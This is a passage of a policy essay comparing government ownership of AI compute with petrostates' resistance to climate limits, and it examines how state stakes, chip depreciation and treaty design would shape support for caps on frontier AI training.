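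Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming and called both hoaxes. His government left the climate agreements although American oil companies are private, and it opposes international regulation of AI while holding a small stake in one chipmaker, Intel. Its attitude is much the same in both fields, whether or not the state owns a stake. Paraguay, the only country that sided with the United States in the vote on the panel, has no comparable stake.

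Two positions in the American debate about ownership are also the reverse of what one would expect if ownership and resistance to limits usually went together. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes both strict regulation and large government stakes in AI companies, according to Ma (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants tighter control of the industry and proposes that the public own half of it.

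Security may explain both the investments and the resistance. The government cited supply chains and national security to justify the Intel deal, and Bessent describes America's lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) finds that governments justify spending on AI infrastructure by appealing to sovereignty, growth and independence from foreign technology. A government that fears dependence on others has a reason both to buy compute and to refuse outside rules. So even if states with larger holdings turn out to resist limits more, the holdings might not be the cause.

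### What officials say about their holdings

When officials in these governments oppose limits on AI, they cite sovereignty, growth, competition and the UN's mandate. None appears to have cited a public holding. The suggestion that a holding might influence policy comes from journalists. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and infers that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. It adds that this incentive would suit Trump's existing policy of light regulation.

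Officials' silence about a financial motive is weak evidence that they have none, because admitting to one would invite accusations of a conflict of interest. Saudi negotiators have spoken openly about oil income, but the climate convention provides for such arguments and no AI agreement does. The holdings may also be too small and too new to have influenced anyone yet.

That could change if governments acquire shares in the companies that train frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes that the government would then have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The idea became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. The timing raises the possibility,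 mostly absent from the oil cases, that a company may offer a government shares partly to influence how the government regulates it. It doesn't prove that OpenAI hoped for gentler treatment, and its chief executive had promoted public ownership before.

Sanders's bill would create a far larger interest. Tom's Hardware reports that his office valued the proposed fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $340 billion a year, and a treaty that reduced the companies' profits would reduce a payment that every voter received. The government would therefore have more to lose from a limit, but the bill would also give the public half of the voting shares, which would give the government more power to make the companies obey one.

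## Where the comparison with petrostates holds and where it fails

Nobody has yet asked the governments that own AI compute to accept a binding cap on it. Whether they would obstruct one as petrostates have obstructed limits on oil depends on how far compute gives them a similar motive and similar means.

### Published arguments for and against the oil analogy

Most writers who compare compute with oil do so to explain why compute makes a country powerful. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that compute is scarce, controllable and concentrated, and has great economic and military value. It puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

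*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts much of this but points out that no single place controls compute the way an oil region controls its oil. A data centre needs chips, software and energy from different suppliers, so an embargo like those of the oil era would be difficult. Gulf states can offer cheap energy and money, but they depend on the United States for the best chips.

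In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks whether any government could become an "AI oil state". A major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. If everything went right, the UAE might reach 5–10% of the world's compute, while the EU's planned gigafactories and France's projects would together supply about 2%. An AI oil state could rent out compute, restrict supply to raise prices, sell to countries that had fallen behind, or threaten to side with China. But Leicht notes that compute owners have no organisation like OPEC to coordinate through. An opinion piece published by illuminem describes a "digital OPEC", but it does not yet exist.

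Yew and colleagues use the history of oil to warn governments that buy "sovereign AI", the data centres, cloud services and models that companies market as giving a country control over its own AI. When Aramco was still an American company, it presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in building a modern state, and the chipmaker Nvidia now uses similar language. Even after producing countries nationalised their oil, they relied on foreign expertise, because their workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while research stayed abroad. A Gulf state with a large data centre may therefore be more like Saudi Arabia in the 1950s, which had the oil but did not run the industry, than Saudi Arabia today.

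Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy a resource found only in certain places, whereas AI companies sell one that they say any country can "grow". A government can build its own compute, but its competitors can too.

Other writers reject the resource view more broadly. ITIF's *Data Isn't the New Oil; That Might Be a Good Thing* (2023) objected to an older slogan because people can copy data at almost no cost and many can use it at once. That objection applies to trained models but not to chips, since a chip busy with one job cannot do another. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* questions the attention that governments pay to chip production, though it allows that export controls probably matter.

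The main alternative to the oil analogy is the nuclear one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals based on it and notes that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they agreed about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that AI could threaten human survival, as nuclear and biological weapons do, but that limiting it could also mean giving up economic gains, as environmental treaties do. Oil is a better guide to the problem of giving up economic gains than to the threat to survival.

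### Income that has not arrived yet

Most governments with AI holdings are still spending on them, so a cap would threaten income they hope for rather than income they already receive. That hope can still make a government resist a cap. A Gulf state counting on AI to replace oil income would lose its economic plan, and the ministers who promoted the plan would lose face. The income could also arrive quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The comparison with petrostates is weak on this point today, but it could become much stronger within a few years if governments begin to rely on AI dividends or taxes.

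### Chips, buildings and contracts

An oil field can produce for decades, but estimates of a chip's useful life range from about three years to nine, partly because people measure different things. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that AI chips physically last seven to nine years and that large cloud companies write them off over six, but that the chips earn most of their money early.

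The lifespan of a chip is uncertain, but on any of the estimates here it is short compared with that of an oil field. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that chips lose their value faster than company accounts suggest, since the rent for Nvidia's H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to around $2.50. In 2026, however, rental prices rose by about 30%. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out compute, signed a contract running into 2029 for chips of a 2020 design. CoreWeave has an interest in advertising such contracts, but its customer's commitment is better evidence than a forecast.

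Buildings and power plants are closer to oil fields because they can last for decades, but they are easier to reuse. An owner can install new chips in an old building, and a power plant with a grid connection can sell its electricity to someone else.

Contracts determine who bears the loss. If a customer has promised to pay for compute until 2029, a cap may hurt the customer before the owner, depending on what the contract says about changes in the law. Contracts can also limit an owner's ability to sell. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that lenders to CoreWeave and two similar companies do not let them sell their servers in the ordinary course of business. A state fund with shares in such a company could still sell them, though probably at a lower price once a cap looked likely.

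### Other work for the same chips

Crude oil has few large markets besides fuel. Chemical companies buy some, but far too little to replace demand from drivers, airlines and shipping companies. By contrast, chips that train AI models can also run them (inference) or do other computing. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as social media recommendations, image and audio generation, biology and robotics.

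Demand for running models is also strong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that openly available models will keep older chips useful. Ornn has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on compute prices, but the prices CoreWeave's customers pay are consistent with its argument.

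This is the most important economic difference between oil and compute if governments cap only the size of training runs. It would matter much less if they capped the total number of chips or restricted the running of models.

### Who suffers the harm, and how soon

Climate damage builds up over decades and falls unevenly, so an oil exporter can sell for years before it suffers much of the harm. If advanced AI escaped human control, the government that had invested in it would be as exposed as any other. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and introduce better safeguards afterwards. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to accept a cap, however much money it lost on its investment.

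Many governments may not believe that losing control of AI is a real danger. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) contrasts climate change, a slow crisis with fairly clear scientific agreement, with AI, a fast one without such agreement. This gives a reluctant government more room to question the danger than Saudi Arabia had in Madrid. Other AI risks would also affect states less evenly than loss of control would. A state might expect cyberattacks or unemployment to hurt its rivals more than itself.

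The comparison therefore fails for a government that fears losing control of AI soon, because delaying limits would endanger the government itself. It holds much better for a government that considers the danger remote or thinks other countries would bear most of it.

### Military value

Oil and compute both have military uses, and governments have used export controls on both against other countries. But a climate treaty that reduced oil use over decades would give armies time to adapt and would not obviously give any country a lead. A cap on AI training could stop one country from gaining a military advantage, or stop another from catching up. The United States and China would therefore have reasons to resist a cap even if neither government owned any data centres. For this reason, resistance to limits on compute is likely to be stronger than the comparison with oil suggests, although fear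 of a rival can also lead governments to accept mutual limits, as it did in nuclear arms control.

### How many states must agree, and who can block

Nearly every country takes part in the climate talks, but an AI agreement could begin with far fewer governments. According to IAPS, the United States and China together have about 90% of AI supercomputing capacity.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead through a small Executive Council. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². People could continue to use existing AI. They expect that the agreement would eventually have to cover every country. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about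 six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps two years if the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere.

No medium-sized investor could block the start of such an agreement, so the Gulf states would not have the power that Saudi Arabia has at a COP. They also need American permission to buy advanced chips. CSIS reports that in late 2025 the United States approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

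The United States and China, however, would each have a complete veto in practice, because a cap that left out either one would achieve little. Kyoto is a closer parallel here than the later COPs, because once the United States had left, Russia could ask for a great deal in return for ratifying. China or the United States could do the same if the other wanted a cap.

An agreement that tracked new chips would also need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, though they own few of the world's AI data centres. IAPS reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processor chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

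### What a cap would put at risk in one data centre

Suppose a state fund puts 10 billion into a data centre, and a cap on the largest training runs takes effect after three years. The example uses these invented assumptions:

- The fund spends 6 billion on chips and 4 billion on buildings, cooling and power connections.
- The chips lose their value in equal steps over five years, and the rest does so over 20 years.
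- The loss from a cap is proportional to the share of the centre's work that disappears and that other customers do not replace.

After three years the chips are worth two-fifths of their cost, or 2.4 billion. The buildings and connections are worth 17/20 of theirs, or 3.4 billion. The fund therefore has 5.8 billion left to lose, and how much of it the cap endangers depends on what the centre was doing:

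| Share of the centre's work that the cap ends | Loss if other uses absorb all of it | Loss if they absorb half | Loss if they absorb none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.29 billion | 0.58 billion |
| 50% | 0 | 1.45 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 100% | 0 | 2.9 billion | 5.8 billion |

For a typical centre that serves an AI developer, 10% may be the most realistic figure. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the runs that produced released models took about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).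 If that split is typical, final runs use roughly 5–11% of a developer's compute.

The 50% row shows what might happen if developers also stopped the research leading up to such runs because they could no longer use the results. The 100% row describes a centre that only trains the largest models.

Other customers would find it harder to take up the freed capacity if every developer stopped at once. If the five largest developers use nearly half of the world's AI compute, and half of that is for research and development, almost a quarter of the world's capacity could become free. Rents would probably fall, and even owners whose chips had never trained a frontier model would lose money. But fast-growing demand could fill the gap within a year or two.

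How much the fund has left to lose also depends on how long the chips last. It would be 3.4 billion, all of it in buildings and connections, if they lasted only three years, and 7.4 billion if they lasted nine. Owners who expect profits beyond what they spent have more at stake than any of these figures.

If the fund had instead put the same 10 billion into an oil field that produces steadily for 30 years, it would still have 9 billion to recover after three years. A limit that cut the field's sales by 30% would put 2.7 billion at risk, compared with at most 0.58 billion in the data centre's 10% case. The difference in future profit is larger still. If each asset earned 1 billion a year above its cost, the field would earn another 27 billion and the existing chips only another 2 billion.

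### Does reinvestment renew the stake?

Owners keep buying chips to replace old ones. If the fund spent 1.2 billion a year to replace a fifth of its chips, their remaining value would fall from 3.6 billion just after each purchase to 2.4 billion just before the next, so the fund would always have something to lose.

This reply is stronger if the fund's spending on chips is growing. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. If the fund increased its chip purchases at that rate, then just after its latest purchase it would still have to recover about 79% of what it had spent on chips over five years. With constant spending, the figure would be 60%. The fund could therefore have far more at stake when a treaty was ready than when the talks began, even though its original chips were worthless by then.

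So the owner's interest can last even though the chips don't, but replacing them gives the owner a choice every year. A fund that expects a cap can buy fewer chips, or chips better suited to inference. An oil state has little choice of this kind, since its reserves are there whether or not it invests. Even when a cap is expected, a company that employs thousands of people and has promised growth may keep buying, and a government that considers AI essential to its security probably will.

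### When a cap would reward existing owners

Oil producers sometimes want limits, because when OPEC members agree to pump less, the price rises and they may earn more from selling less. A cap on the number of AI chips could have the same effect. Suppose governments allowed only existing owners to operate large data centres, and this left capacity 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. If rents rose by 25% as a result, the owners' total income would be 12.5% higher (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125). They might then support the cap and oppose any newcomer's request for a share.

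This would depend on how governments gave out the rights. If they auctioned them, the public would collect much of the gain, and if they reserved some for poorer countries, existing owners would get less. Owners would also have little reason to limit supply voluntarily, because an idle chip loses value without earning anything, whereas oil left in the ground can still be sold later.

A cap on the size of training runs works differently because it reduces demand for compute without reducing supply. Chip owners would probably lose, while developers of the best existing models might gain if nobody could train a better one.

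That gain might not last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, because frontier models have only a small lead. Since January 2026, openly available models have lagged the best closed ones by only about four months. Scher and colleagues also cite a historical estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly four times the compute that their draft treaty would allow, so at that rate a permitted training run could match it in about 15 months.

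Their treaty would also restrict the research behind those improvements, which would protect the leaders for longer. Poorer countries could reasonably object that such an agreement locks in the advantage of the companies and states that moved first. The objection would resemble the complaint that industrial countries used up the room for emissions and then asked everyone else to stop.

### Four kinds of holders and how they might act

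The predictions below assume that a government acts mainly in its financial and security interests. They are about a cap on large training runs that leaves existing models in use.

| Type of public stake | Likely conduct | What would change it | Evidence that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholder, such as the United States in Intel | Takes the position it would have taken without the shares | AI payments become important to the budget or to voters | It weakens a cap to protect companies it part-owns, at a cost to its security |
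| State-fund investor, such as the UAE | Accepts the cap if it can keep selling inference, but asks for time and access to chips | AI income replaces oil income in the budget | It refuses a cap that would hardly reduce its income |
| State-directed industry, such as China's | Accepts if its rival is equally bound and it can check compliance | It expects to overtake its rival soon | It refuses a verifiable cap mainly to protect company profits |
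| Host of foreign data centres, such as Norway | Follows the country that supplies the chips and models, and defends local jobs and electricity sales | The agreement would move chips to other countries | It blocks a cap that its supplier has accepted and that leaves its centres busy |

A government can belong to more than one row. The UAE is both an investor and a host, and OpenAI's plans for Norway would bring foreign compute to a country with a large savings fund and a long record of supporting treaties. If Norway accepted a cap on AI, its support for treaties would explain the decision at least as well as its kind of stake would.

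Hosts are hard to predict because their leverage depends on how scarce electricity is elsewhere. If American companies cannot find enough at home, a host can ask for more in return for its consent, but if they can, an uncooperative host may lose their business.

State direction of companies could make limits on AI compute easier or harder to achieve. China's government could order its companies to stop a training run sooner than a democracy could pass a law requiring it, but it could also hide a run more easily. A rival would therefore ask for more intrusive inspections, and China might refuse them for reasons unrelated to income.

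### Tactics that would carry over from the climate talks

Technical objections would be the easiest tactic to reuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. A government could refuse a cap because it honestly could not verify it, or demand perfect verification to delay, much as Saudi Arabia demanded more emphasis on scientific uncertainty. An observer could distinguish the two by asking what standard of verification the government would accept and whether it would meanwhile allow inspectors into data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose.

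The tactic of linking one negotiation to another would also carry over. A state whose fund invests in compute could insist that talks on limits advance only as fast as talks on access to chips, just as Saudi Arabia tied progress on emissions limits to progress on adaptation and response measures. Many poorer countries want more compute, so the demand would attract sincere allies. Objectors could also propose limiting harmful uses instead of training, much as Saudi Arabia has argued for limiting emissions without naming fuels. That argument has some merit for specific misuses, but limits on use would not help if the danger came from the trained system itself.

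Natorski reports that Russia and Iran appealed to sovereignty at UNESCO, so that argument would need no adaptation. States would find it harder to hide behind a large bloc in talks between two or three governments, where everyone can see who is objecting.

Each year of delay in cutting emissions adds to the total emissions on which warming depends, whereas each year of delay in limiting AI compute may make the limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If the compute needed for a given capability continued to fall threefold each year, that limit would have to drop to about two chips after two years to keep the same level of control.

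### Design choices that would blunt them

**Membership.** Governments could begin with the states that have most of the compute or make the equipment for it, then offer the rest access to chips and AI services for permitted uses. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could withhold the best chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". Few outsiders can make advanced chips. A group of small oil producers cannot do anything comparable, because outsiders can pump more oil. Countries without a say may see the agreement as a cartel and help others evade it. Promising them membership early, with a timetable, would make that accusation less persuasive.

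Majority voting would stop a minor investor from blocking a technical update, although the shipping vote showed that a powerful state can pressure voters. Majority voting would also do less to bind the largest powers. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) describes an argument by Maggi and Morelli that unanimity may be the only rule members will respect when nobody can enforce decisions from outside. What happens by default when members disagree may therefore matter more than the size of the majority. If a cap expires unless everyone renews it, an objector can end it by waiting. Keeping the cap in place until members agree to relax it would give owners who want to train larger models a reason to negotiate, because delay would prolong the limit.

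States may refuse to join a cap that they cannot leave. Finke recommends a fixed first period, in which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limit, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, which indicates how quickly an outsider could catch up. He also warns that a fixed end date would give lobbyists a target, and that companies would work to satisfy any condition for relaxation whether or not AI had become safer. An independent test that companies could not easily game would help with the second problem, but nobody has yet designed one that governments accept.

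Compensating owners for stranded chips would be more feasible than replacing decades of oil income. In the example's worst case, full compensation would be a single payment of 5.8 billion. But if governments promised to pay for all chips, owners would have a reason to buy more before the cap began, so payments should cover only chips bought before an announced date. Guaranteed permission to run existing models might be cheaper than cash. Neither would satisfy a government concerned mainly about falling behind a rival. That government would want inspections and equal limits instead.

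The Kigali Amendment suggests that a later deadline can win over a reluctant state when it loses little from the limit. Five years' notice would let the owner in the example write off every chip it had already bought. But over those years the compute needed for a given capability could fall threefold annually, or 243-fold in total, so a cap on run size would restrain much less by the time it took effect. Short notice with limited compensation would therefore be safer than a long transition. Governments would also find it easier to agree before AI income begins to pay for public services, when most owners would be giving up only projected income.
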